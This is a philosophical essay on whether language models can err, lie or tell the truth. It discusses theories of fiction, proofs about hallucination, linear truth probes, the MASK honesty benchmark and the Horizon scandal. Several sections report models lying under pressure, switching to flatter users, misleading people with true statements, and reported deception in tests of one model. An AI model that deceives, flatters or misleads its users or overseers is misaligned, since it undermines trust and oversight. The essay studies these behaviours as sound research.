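According to Searle, a novelist *pretends* to make statements, without meaning to deceive anyone, and the conventions of fiction exempt her, unlike a liar, from the rule that she must believe what she writes. The philosopher Kendall Walton explains fiction through its audience. In his theory, as Mallory describes it, something is fictional if a game of make-believe directs the players to imagine it, and a *prop* is an object whose features help to settle what they should imagine. An actor playing Brutus could use a banana as the dagger, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. Walton even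 allows for a story that nobody wrote, such as cracks in a rock that happen to spell out "Once upon a time there were three bears". For Searle the cracks would not be fiction, because nobody is pretending anything.

Both theories explain why an actor's "Fire!" is not a warning. On Searle's view, the actor only pretends to warn people, and on Walton's, the audience should imagine that his character is warning someone. Davidson imagined a real fire breaking out during the scene. The actor shouts "Fire!" again, and then "I mean it! Look at the smoke!" The audience stays seated, because a playwright could have written those lines too. Davidson concluded that no words can guarantee that a speaker is asserting something. So a chatbot can't guarantee that its answer is an assertion by adding "This is a fact."

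Stories can still deceive readers. The narrator of Chuck Palahniuk's *Fight Club* says that he met a man called Tyler, and readers learn later that he and Tyler are the same person. They may feel fooled, but they have no reason to call Palahniuk a liar. Claims about the real world are harder to classify. In his account of Waterloo in *Les Misérables*, Victor Hugo correctly says that Napoleon was an artillery officer. Suppose he had written that Napoleon had no artillery training, hoping that readers would believe it. Some philosophers would call that a lie, because they think a novel can contain real assertions. Others would say that Hugo had misled his readers without lying, because he could have told a critic "I didn't mean that it was actually true", which a historian could not. The second view seems better, though it gives novelists an excuse for misleading readers.

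People can also lie, or make mistakes, *about* a story. Someone who tells a friend that Captain Ahab kills the whale in *Moby-Dick* is lying if she knows how the book ends. Lorusso mistakenly writes that Madame Bovary dies under a train, which is how Anna Karenina dies; Emma Bovary takes arsenic. A speaker does need to understand fiction to tell the small share of truths that are about novels, because she has to know that Emma's death is a fact about a book and not about a woman in Normandy.

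We can imagine a fishing village whose people have no stories, plays or games of make-believe. They lie about where the fish are, catch one another lying, and admit it when they have misjudged the weather, so they have signs they can use to lie and they know the difference between truth and error. Their children learn to deceive. A woman who has seen a storm coming tells her neighbour about it because she wants him to stay ashore. It is very hard to deny that she has told him the truth, although neither of them has any idea of fiction. If this village is possible, the arguments about lying and error don't show that telling the truth requires an understanding of fiction.

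A defender of step 4 could reply that the villagers must be able to think about situations that aren't real, since every liar describes one, and that this ability is already a rudimentary grasp of fiction. This reading makes the requirement more plausible, but it also reduces it to an understanding of falsehood, so step 4 would no longer need the word "fiction".

### What children do first

We can partly test this by looking at children. If putting something forward as true requires an understanding of fiction, children shouldn't be able to do it until they understand fiction.

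Children begin to inform people very early. Ulf Liszkowski and colleagues (2006) had an adult use an object in front of infants aged 12 and 18 months. The object then ended up somewhere else, and she looked around for it. The infants often pointed to it, and pointed less to another object that had also moved but she didn't need. This looks like an attempt to let someone know where something is, before most of the infants could put two words together. But a point isn't a statement, and we can't be sure what they had in mind.

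Children usually start simple pretending, such as drinking from an empty cup, during their second year. In a study published in 1994, Alan Leslie tested whether two-year-olds can also follow the logic of a pretence. An experimenter pretended to fill two cups with tea, then turned one upside down and shook it. When asked which cup was empty, the children picked the one that had been turned over, though both had been empty all along. They could work out what was true in the game without expecting real tea to have spilled.

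Lying seems to come a little later. Angela Evans and Kang Lee (2013) asked 65 two- and three-year-olds not to peek at a toy, then left them alone with it. About 80 per cent peeked. Of those who peeked, most of the two-year-olds confessed when asked, and the older children were more likely to deny it. Most of the children who denied it then gave themselves away, because they couldn't pretend not to know what the toy was.

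These ages don't fit well with a version of step 4 that requires the ability to lie. It would be strange to say that a two-year-old who admits to peeking isn't telling the truth because she hasn't yet learned to deny it. The version about fiction is harder to test, because pretending and talking develop at about the same time. Few children make many statements before they start to pretend, so a defender can claim that children who tell the truth can already pretend. But the timing isn't evidence that one ability depends on the other, since children also learn to run and climb stairs at about that age.

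We might learn more from people who pretend unusually little. Simon Baron-Cohen (1987) found that fewer autistic children pretended spontaneously than children with Down's syndrome or typically developing children. Yet autistic people aren't considered less truthful, and they even have a reputation for frankness. This isn't because they can't lie. Annie Li and colleagues (2011) found that autistic children, like other children, lied to hide something they had done and to be polite, though they found it harder to keep a lie going. The comparison is limited because a child who seldom starts a game of pretend may still understand one that somebody else starts. But it doesn't support the idea that people need fiction to tell the truth.

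### Make-believe with chatbots

Even if telling the truth doesn't require fiction, fiction may be the best description of what happens when people talk to machines. Mallory argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, because there is no communicative intention behind them, but that they are meaningful within a game of make-believe that its users play.

Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. Its most famous role was a therapist called DOCTOR, which turned people's remarks into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He took this as a sign that the program could induce delusions in normal people. Mallory doubts it. If she had believed that DOCTOR was a person, she should have worried about switching it off at night and marvelled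 at being among the first people to meet a new form of life. More likely, she was absorbed in a kind of play, as theatregoers are when they cry at a character's death, and didn't want a colleague to watch.

Mallory uses another of Walton's ideas to explain how people learn facts from chatbots, which is that we sometimes use make-believe to find out about the real world. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites us to imagine Italy as a boot, and we learn where the town is. When Siri "says" that a film starts at eight, we imagine that a speaker has told us so, and we can learn the time because the system has a reliable link to the cinema's listings. We can play a similar game with a Ouija board, but we learn nothing from it because it has no such link. Mallory says we also make believe that pocket calculators answer our questions, and we can rely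 on them because what they display matches the result of a correct sum.

On this account, only the people need to understand make-believe. Mallory therefore accepts the conclusion of step 5, that the machine itself tells us nothing, but not on the grounds that the machine fails to understand fiction. The account also leaves room for a kind of error, because in the game we play with the faulty adder, a character wrongly tells us that 7 + 5 is 10.

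People probably don't imagine as much as Mallory's account requires. He quotes the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who writes of putting questions to a thermometer, but we can find out how cold it is without imagining that anyone has spoken. If reading a thermometer counts as make-believe, then calling a chatbot's answers fictional doesn't tell us much about chatbots. The account is also hard to apply to people who aren't pretending. Mallory accepts that someone who argues with a social media bot, thinking it is a person, is simply mistaken. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* are a harder case, because they presumably knew that ChatGPT was a program. They still believed its claim that the rulings were real and submitted them to a judge, which people don't do with things they regard as make-believe. Mallory could say that the lawyers mistook a fiction for a factual report, as some viewers do with the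 film *Fargo*, but then make-believe doesn't explain their trust in ChatGPT.

### Playing a part

In *Role Play with Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023) suggest that we think of the chatbot, rather than its user, as the one pretending. On their account, it plays a character, usually a helpful assistant, and produces lines that fit the conversation so far. They don't mean that the model has decided to play a part. They intend the comparison to let us describe the chatbot's behaviour in familiar terms without assuming that it has a human mind.

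"Role play with large language models" uses the game of twenty questions to illustrate how a chatbot plays a part. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot can say that it has thought of something and answer every question consistently, although nothing has settled which object it is. If the user has it regenerate its final answer, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. When a person says "I've thought of something", the statement is normally true, but the chatbot says it as part of the role it is playing.

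The comparison also lets Shanahan and his colleagues sort false outputs without deciding whether a model has beliefs. A chatbot may make something up. It may give a false answer "in good faith", meaning that the answer matches its training data, as when a model trained in 2021 names France as football's world champions after Argentina has won the title. Or it may be playing a character who deceives people. Only this third case resembles lying, and even then we could say that the character is lying rather than the model.

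After playing a clerk on stage, an actor can speak as himself, for example to tell a friend when his train leaves. Shanahan and his colleagues think there is no such person behind the chatbot's characters, because a model that stops playing a pirate goes back to playing an assistant. If the chatbot is always playing a role, it may seem that it can never speak for itself and so can never be truthful.

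But "role" can mean a part in a play or a job. A station clerk has a role too, and she follows a sort of script, but she isn't pretending to give out train times. She differs from an actor because passengers and her employer hold her to the truth of what she says. A company that offers the public an assistant for checking train times has given it a role closer to the clerk's than to the actor's. The assistant may still not be truthful, because it may have no beliefs to express, but the claim that "it is only playing a role" can't settle the matter by itself.

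### Writing a story and understanding one

In *Borges and AI* (2023), Léon Bottou and Bernhard Schölkopf describe language models as machines for producing fiction. They ask us to imagine a machine that can plausibly continue any text. Adding a line turns the text into a different story, which the machine then continues. Truth and intention play no part in how a perfect machine of this kind works, because it only writes what the story so far requires.

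Sometimes the most fitting way to continue a text is with the truth. A thriller can continue "The train leaves at" with any time that suits the plot, but in a copy of the railway's timetable, the real time fits best. A good enough fiction machine would therefore produce many true sentences, as a historical novelist does. Bottou and Schölkopf's comparison to a fiction machine also fits a model trained only to predict text better than one that has also been rewarded for correct answers.

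Whether such a machine tells *stories* depends on the theory of fiction. If Searle is right, a storyteller pretends to assert things, and it is hard to see how something that can't make assertions could pretend to make them. Steps 4 and 5 would then imply that a computer can tell neither stories nor the truth. On Walton's theory, the machine's text can be fiction once readers use it as a prop, like the cracks in the rock. The name "fiction machine" fits Walton's sense of fiction, but a machine can produce fiction in that sense without understanding what fiction is.

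An early example is *1 the Road*, a novel that Ross Goodwin's laptop printed on receipt paper while he drove along the route of Jack Kerouac's *On the Road*. Open for Debate's *Truth, fiction and LLMs* (2024) explains that a camera, a microphone and a GPS unit fed a neural network during the drive. The book opens by giving the time as nine seventeen in the morning. That may well have been the time, but nothing suggests that the network processed the time differently from the fictional details. The article contrasts such a novel with one by a reflective observer, whose experience of the world might help readers understand some truth about it.

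Children also produce fiction before they fully understand it. Angeline Lillard (1993) told four- and five-year-olds about a troll called Moe, who was hopping like a kangaroo but had never heard of kangaroos. Many of the children said he was pretending to be one. They had been pretending for years, but hadn't yet realised that you must have a thing in mind to pretend to be it. So writing a story on request doesn't show that a model understands fiction, although we wouldn't say the children understood nothing about it.

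A better sign of understanding is the ability to tell which facts hold both in a story and in the real world. Suppose a user asks for a story in which a clerk says that the last train leaves at midnight, and then asks when the last train really leaves. A reader who understands fiction won't use the clerk's line as evidence. She also knows that some facts carry over, so if the story is set in Paris, the real map of Paris still applies. A program could pass the simplest of these tests by following a rule, such as ignoring everything after the word "story". Such a rule would be much less reliable for a novel that contains real history, or for a user who switches from asking for a plot to asking for medical advice without saying so.

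This ability matters more for a language model than for the woman in the fishing village, who has never come across a story and so can't mistake one for a report. A language model's training texts include both novels and timetables, and a sentence such as "The train leaves at 9:14" can look the same in either.

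## What do experiments on language models show about error, truth and lying?

A language model learns from novels as well as factual texts, so it can be expected to sometimes write something false. Kalai and colleagues prove that even if every sentence in the training texts is true, a model fitted closely to them will still write falsehoods about facts that follow no pattern.

### Falsehoods from true texts

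"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as its main example. A person's name doesn't reveal her birthday, so a model can learn the date only from a text that mentions it. In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

The proof compares writing sentences with judging them. Suppose we assemble a quiz in which half the sentences are true ones from the training texts and half are false ones picked at random. We don't ask the model anything. We just say that it accepts a sentence if it gives that sentence a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false sentences. Then

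error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in the quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of acceptable sentences. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the sentences it accepts and their total frequency in the training texts. Basic training tends to make δ small.

A model can make two kinds of mistake on the quiz, and both lead to false output. It can accept a false sentence, which it then has a fair chance of writing itself. It can also reject true sentences, which means it gives them too little probability. When δ is small, most of the missing probability goes to false sentences. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know". If the model gets a tenth of the quiz wrong and δ is 0, at least 19 per cent of its answers will be wrong.

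Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many errors rare facts cause. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training texts appear only once, they expect a model that has had only its initial training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

This is awkward for Rehak, who holds that a language model's purpose is to reproduce the relations between words in its training texts. A model that matched error-free texts perfectly would write nothing false, so an invented birthday is a failure even by the standard Rehak accepts.

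We can compare a model with its training texts without dividing sentences into valid and erroneous ones. If no text gives 3 July as Kalai's birthday and the model makes that date likely, it has departed from the texts, whatever the date means. This comparison avoids an objection that a defender of step 3 could make to the proof, which is that it assumes such a division and that people draw it.

Some wrong answers have causes other than missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. The right answer is 1. Language models receive words in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's failure to a poor model rather than poor data, so it resembles the Pentium's design fault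 more than a stuck wire.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers train models further after this basic stage, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues think many remain because of how researchers grade models. Nine of the ten popular tests they looked at gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so abstaining never scores better than guessing.

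They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and taking off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. For a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

This is above 0, the score for abstaining, only when *p* is above 0.75.

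| Chance of being right | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.3 | −1.8 |
| 60% | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| 75% | +0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.9 | +0.6 |

The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both are certain to answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 30 per cent chance of getting each of the other 40 right. One abstains on those 40, while the other guesses and gets 12 right. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the guesser wins by 72 points to 60. With a penalty of three points per wrong answer, it loses 84 points for its 28 errors and finishes on −12, while the other stays on 60.

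The people who rate answers during training can have a similar effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a plausible made-up answer may score higher than an admission of ignorance.

A wrong guess counts as an error even on a test that encourages guessing, because it gets no points precisely because it is wrong. A defender of the original argument will still like these findings, since the model did what its training and tests rewarded, and we should blame whoever wrote the marking scheme if we dislike the result. That seems right about the blame, but the answer is still wrong, just as a pupil who guesses sensibly in an exam can get the question wrong.

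The penalty also shows the difference between a bad answer and a bad decision to answer. If a model answers at 60 per cent confidence and is right, its answer is true, even though it did not follow an instruction to stay silent.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply to claims of this kind with a counterexample, a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic, and otherwise prints "I don't know". The two results are compatible if "I don't know" counts as a mismatch in the proof and as an acceptable answer in the counterexample.

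Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, had earlier reached a related result about programs in general. They describe collections of arithmetic problems that can each be worded in many ways. If each problem has one fixed wording, there is a program that answers them all correctly. But a program that accepts every wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, even with unlimited time and memory. They conclude that a program that accepts every wording can avoid wrong answers only if it sometimes says "I don't know".

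The programs in this theorem are abstract machines in Turing's sense, so they can't make errors of functioning, but the theorem shows that some of them can't avoid errors of conclusion. A defender can still say that these are errors only by the standards of arithmetic, though few people would ask for a better standard for sums.

### Reading truth from a model's activity

Everything so far concerns what a model writes. Some researchers have looked inside models for evidence on steps 4 and 5, which are about whether a machine can take anything to be true.

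As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers turns the text so far into a long list of numbers. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers give the model thousands of sentences known to be true or false, record these numbers at the end of each sentence, and train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to tell the true sentences from the false ones. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the sentence is true.

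Suppose the activity for each sentence is just two numbers, and the probe's weights are 2 and −1. A sentence with activity (0.5, −1) gets a total of 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, which the standard formula 1/(1 + e^−total) turns into a probability of 0.88 that the sentence is true. A sentence with activity (−1, 0.5) gets −2.5, or a probability of 0.08. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, and if true sentences lie further along it than false ones, researchers call it a *truth direction*.

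Early results were encouraging. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier, somewhat more complex than a linear probe, on the hidden layers of two models to tell true sentences from false ones. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives its accuracy as 71 per cent. Asking the model whether a sentence was true, after showing it five examples, gave 53 per cent, little better than chance. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then found that linear probes were enough. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) credits them with showing that the truth direction carries over from one field of fact to another. It also describes earlier work by Collin Burns and colleagues, who found a truth direction without labelling any sentences, by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

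In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested the methods of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues, and reported that both methods failed to generalise "in very basic ways". For example, Azaria and Mitchell had trained their classifier only on affirmative sentences, and according to *Truth is Universal* (2024), it failed on sentences containing "not".

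A probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" might detect whether a city and a country belong together rather than whether the sentence is true. It would still do very well in training, but it would misclassify "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false because Paris and Australia don't belong together.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if models do have beliefs. But *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a summary of their paper, says that arguments ruling out machine beliefs in advance rest on a philosophical mistake. A system may need to track the truth to do something else well, and whether language models do so is largely a question for experiment.

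### What the newer probes find

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) studied this problem in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* by training linear probes at every layer of four small models, on statements about cities and on arithmetic. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. The table gives some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

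| Training sentences | Test sentences | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is in France", layers 4 to 10 | The same with "not" | About 0 |
| One-step sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", layer 25 | Simple statements about where cities are | 0.96 |
| "Exactly 2 of" two cities are in a country, layer 25 | The same claim about five cities | 0.57 |
| "Exactly 2 of" five cities are in a country, layer 25 | New sentences of the same type | 0.82 |

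The first row confirms the suspicion about negation, but only for the early layers. By the middle layers, a probe trained on affirmative sentences also worked well on negated ones. More surprisingly, the second row shows that a direction that separates right sums from wrong ones also separates true statements about Paris from false ones, though sums and statements about Paris have almost nothing in common except being right or wrong.

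The last two rows show that once the model has to keep count over a longer list, the direction from the easier task is nearly useless, although a probe trained on the harder task still works fairly well. The same decline occurs in arithmetic from one-step to three-step sums. Just putting "Is the following correct?" before a sentence also changes the direction considerably. Poulis and colleagues warn that the sentences in their data get longer as the tasks get harder, and that their models are small.

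The evidence is more favourable in larger models. *Social Priors* (October 2026) fitted one direction on Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 200 new statements in each of 15 models. The median AUROC was 0.96, and further training of the models had not degraded it. That score is good for research but poor for practical detection, because at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate the median probe found only half of the target cases.

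A defender of the original argument can accept all of this. In her view, a truth direction is a natural sign, which a researcher reads as a mechanic reads a gauge. The researcher supplied the labels "true" and "false", and the model didn't take anything to be true. But the results weaken the idea that every output accurately reflects the machine's state. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier extracted information about falsity that the model's answers didn't use. If a model's internal activity separates true from false better than its answers do, the answers are a poor guide to that activity.

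A critic needs evidence that an internal state helps produce the model's sentence, since on Bernard Williams's view a truthful speaker says something *because* she believes it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 1,024 factual questions. They added a truth direction to the model's activity and measured how strongly it then favoured correct answers over wrong ones of the same type, such as one person's name over another's.

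Directions from particular fields of fact raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5 per cent on average. The general direction, which detected truth across all fields, lowered the odds by about 7 per cent. The general direction is therefore not a good candidate for the belief behind an answer, even though it is the best sign of truth in general. The narrower directions are better candidates, though their effects were small and seldom turned a wrong answer into a right one.

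### Frodo and the boiling point of water

Ying and colleagues also provide one of the few tests that include fiction. They assembled true and false statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, ethical and fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is right about *The Lord of the Rings*). In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four.

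So a probe trained only on facts like the boiling point of water also classifies the sentence about Frodo as true. Someone who accepts step 4 will see this as confirmation. A person who told us that water boils at 100 degrees and that Frodo went to Mordor, without distinguishing the two claims, wouldn't seem to understand the difference between fact and fiction.

But most people would mark both sentences as true in a quiz too, because they would read the one about Frodo as a claim about a book, as we do with claims about Emma Bovary's death. The experiment doesn't test whether the model can also distinguish fact from fiction. To test that, researchers would have to compare "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" with something like "A real person called Frodo once walked to a real place called Mordor". A model that can do this should classify the first as true and the second as false, and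 its activity should differ accordingly.

The shared direction also raises an older worry, that training gives a model's states the function of indicating what people write rather than what is true. Texts are as consistent about Frodo as they are about water. The five types of statement don't distinguish between the two functions, because what people write is right in nearly all of them, so common misconceptions would be a better test.

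Pretence had a much larger effect. In one set of examples, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and had it produce true and false statements. They labelled the true statements as lies because the user had asked for falsehoods. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55 on this set, close to chance. A probe that still tracked truth would have scored near 0, since the labels were reversed. The result suggests that the instruction to pretend had disrupted the internal signal that the probes detect.

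An actor who plays a liar still knows what is true. If a model's sign of truth fades whenever the model plays a part, that sign doesn't persist through pretence as an actor's beliefs do. This supports the defender and makes it harder to claim that a model keeps its own opinions beneath its roles. The evidence isn't decisive, because Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their examples together did well on every set, including pretence.

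### What is so and what someone believes

Davidson thought a believer must understand that beliefs can be mistaken. We can at least ask whether a model correctly handles sentences about mistaken beliefs.

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested fifteen models on 13,000 questions built from 1,000 sentences, half of them true and half false. In one question, the user says he believes that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, then asks whether he believes it. The answer is yes, whether or not knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, but GPT-4o replied that it couldn't determine what the user believed.

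The models confirmed that a user held a stated belief 92.1 per cent of the time when the belief was true, but only 54.4 per cent of the time when it was false. They confirmed that a third person held a false belief 80.7 per cent of the time. In another case, a user said he believed that Geoffrey Hinton had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and GPT-4o answered that he did not believe it, on the grounds that Hinton hadn't won. Hinton had won, but too recently for the prize to appear in the model's training texts.

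These answers resemble those of the three-year-olds who say that Maxi will look for his chocolate where it really is, because both state the facts when the question is about a belief. A defender of step 4 could fairly say that a system that answers this way hasn't grasped the difference between believing something and being right.

The gap in scores between "I" and a third person makes me doubt that reading. A model with no concept of false belief should do equally badly with both. It seems more likely that the models' further training interfered. Developers teach assistants to correct users' misconceptions, and a user who says that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis looks like someone to correct. People also almost never ask, "Do I believe what I have just said I believe?", so a human being might suspect a trick. The study is also two years old, and developers have since replaced the models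 in it, so its 2024 percentages don't describe current systems.

### Saying one thing and holding another

Nothing in these tests gives a model a reason to say what isn't so. *The MASK Benchmark*, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published in March 2025, was designed to provide one. Its 1,500 examples each contain a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. (It was 11.4 per cent.)

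To find out what the model holds true, the researchers first ask it neutrally three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions to check that its answers are consistent. If they aren't, the model counts as having no belief on the matter. Separately, they give it a *pressure prompt*, a realistic request that makes a false statement convenient. For example, they might ask it to write a speech for a politician who claims to have abolished poverty. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in the benchmark, including requests to invent statistics, continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and stand by an earlier false claim.

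Another language model then identifies which answer each response commits to, and a program compares the answers. If the statement made under pressure contradicts the belief, the benchmark counts the statement as a lie. It would therefore classify Sartre's prisoner, who told the truth by accident, as a liar, but not a model that sincerely repeats a misconception.

Of the ten models in its main results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6 per cent of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0 per cent. GPT-4o lied in 44.5 per cent. Many responses were evasive, so no model was plainly honest in more than 46 per cent of examples. Developers have since replaced these models too.

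Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 87 per cent) but to be less honest (minus 60 per cent). The scoring may explain part of the negative correlation. By the benchmark's definition, a model can't lie if it has no consistent belief, and smaller models more often lack one. If a model lies in 30 of 100 examples and has no belief in 20, its rate of lying is 30 per cent of all the examples but 37.5 per cent of those in which it could lie. Still, the findings rule out the idea that a model that knows more will automatically be more honest.

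MASK uses the traditional definition of lying, which requires an intention to make someone believe the statement. It builds that intention into the situation rather than testing for it. It uses requests whose results someone could plausibly use to mislead people, and leaves out obvious fiction and role play.

A defender of step 5 could reply that MASK shows only that a model's output depends on its input, which nobody denied. A departure board that shows times from the real timetable on weekdays and from an advertising leaflet at weekends also gives different output under different conditions, but it doesn't lie. On her view, the politician's speechwriter is the only person involved who wants to deceive anyone.

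The comparison with the board is too simple, because the board's weekday answer doesn't affect anything else it does. In MASK, an answer counts as a belief only if it stays the same when the question is reworded and agrees with the answers to related questions, which is part of what functionalists require of a belief. So I think the benchmark gives fair evidence of something belief-like, and much weaker evidence of intention.

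As a further check, the researchers removed the pressure after GPT-4o had responded and asked it about its earlier statement. Its reports of having lied matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6 per cent of cases. This check is not fully independent of the benchmark, because a model that gives one answer under neutral questioning will probably reject the opposite answer under neutral questioning, whoever gave it.

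### Flattery and misleading truths

A truth probe should detect when a model gives an answer that its internal state represents as false. Ying and colleagues tested this with sycophantic answers. They asked a model science and mathematics questions and recorded its answers. Then they asked again, adding that the user had, for example, a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley and believed the answer was A. They collected the cases in which the model switched to the user's answer and called them sycophantic lies.

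Probes trained on ordinary truths scored about 0.55 on these cases, so they barely distinguished the answers the model had switched from those it had kept. A probe trained on the flattery examples themselves did very well. The model's internal state therefore differed when it switched its answer, but not in the way it usually differs between true and false statements.

One explanation is that the models weren't lying. If a mathematician from Berkeley tells me the answer is A, I may well change my mind and say "A" sincerely. MASK avoids this problem by leaving out prompts that offer new evidence, but the flattery test includes them. Another explanation, which Ying and colleagues favour, is that further training changes how a model represents flattery. On this account, the training that makes a model agreeable also makes its flattery harder to detect. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes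 for ordinary truths scored 0.74 on flattery before that training and 0.62 after it.

Truth probes also have trouble with deception that involves no falsehood. A clerk who wants a passenger to miss the 9:14 train can say, truthfully, that there is also one at 9:40. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some of them reliably misled people without stating anything false. A probe that looks for falsehoods has nothing to detect in such cases, so a negative result doesn't prove honesty, and the probe can't be used to detect intentions.

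### Mistakes and deception as developers use the words

Developers need to distinguish a system that gives a wrong answer out of ignorance from one that gives it despite having the right answer available, because the two need different remedies. They can't wait for philosophers to agree about belief. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) includes this distinction in its terms. It says that an AI system makes a *mistake* when a short series of its outputs directly causes harm that the developer didn't intend, and the system "did not know that the outputs would lead to harmful consequences". Its example is a system running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it isn't aware that the line needs maintenance.

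If the system causes such harm *knowingly*, they call it misalignment, which includes deception. For example, a system might give confident answers that satisfy its human overseers, though it knows the answers are wrong. They expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes, through better capabilities, thorough testing and gradual release. For misalignment, they propose closer oversight and monitoring, and advise treating the system rather like an untrustworthy employee.

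The definition of a mistake is narrower than the everyday one because it covers only harmful outputs, so a wrong birthday in a trivia game wouldn't qualify. "Knowingly" has a much broader meaning than usual. Shah and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "a very expansive notion" of knowing, which includes a bias that works like an instinct, and even cases where training has led a system to "honestly believe" that some harmful action is good. Misalignment in this sense can therefore occur without deception.

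Knowledge, rather than intention, distinguishes the two categories. This is awkward for a defender of the original argument, who thinks that a machine never knows anything. For her, every harmful output meets the condition "did not know", so under Google DeepMind's definition she would have to say that machines make mistakes all the time. To avoid this, she has to treat "know" as shorthand for whatever the tests detect, such as a right answer to a neutral question. She can then keep the practical distinction. The MASK results suggest that it is worth keeping, because adding knowledge to a model that already gives the right answer without pressure would not make it give that answer under pressure.

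In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of deception in tests. Here "deception" means that the system misled its testers, or tended to, in a way they didn't attribute to its ignorance. That is reason enough to hold back a release, but it doesn't show that the system wanted anyone to believe anything. Training that rewarded misleading output can produce a pattern of such output without the system having an aim at any particular moment.

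Testers could look for an aim as we looked for the intention to inform a passenger about her train, by varying what the listener already believes and watching how the system responds. If it stops making a false claim once the listener accepts it, tries a different one when she has doubts, and switches to a misleading truth when she can check the facts, then its behaviour depends on her state of mind. If it repeats the same false sentence whatever she thinks, it has misled her, but not on purpose.

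## Who answers for a false output if the machine cannot err?

A developer who finds a false output in testing can hold back the system, but someone who has already relied on a false output, or faces an accusation because of one, needs to know who answers for it. Some people use the claim that computers can't make mistakes to argue that an output must be right. Others use it to shift blame from the machine to a person or organisation when an output is wrong.

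The original argument supports only the attempt to shift blame, because even if step 3 is right, the faulty adder's 10 is still the wrong sum. In Britain, though, a false belief that a computer's figures had to be right helped send innocent people to prison.

### The Horizon scandal

Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, which began installing it in branches in about September 1999. Many branches belong to postmasters, who run them under contract and had to repay losses. Horizon recorded how much cash a branch should have. If the postmaster counted less, the branch had a shortfall.

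A shortfall can appear because money is missing or because the record is wrong. Suppose a branch holds £5,000 and receives another £8,000, but the software records the delivery twice. The record then shows £21,000 while the postmaster counts £13,000, so £8,000 appears to be missing even though nobody has taken any money.

The official inquiry into the scandal, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), found that bugs in Horizon sometimes produced losses that were "illusory rather than real". Some Fujitsu employees knew this could happen before the Post Office installed the system, and postmasters began complaining almost as soon as they had it. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Between 2000 and 2013 it prosecuted people in England and Wales, using Horizon data to prove that money was missing and claiming that only theft, fraud or false accounting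 by the accused could explain the loss. Prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland brought similar cases.

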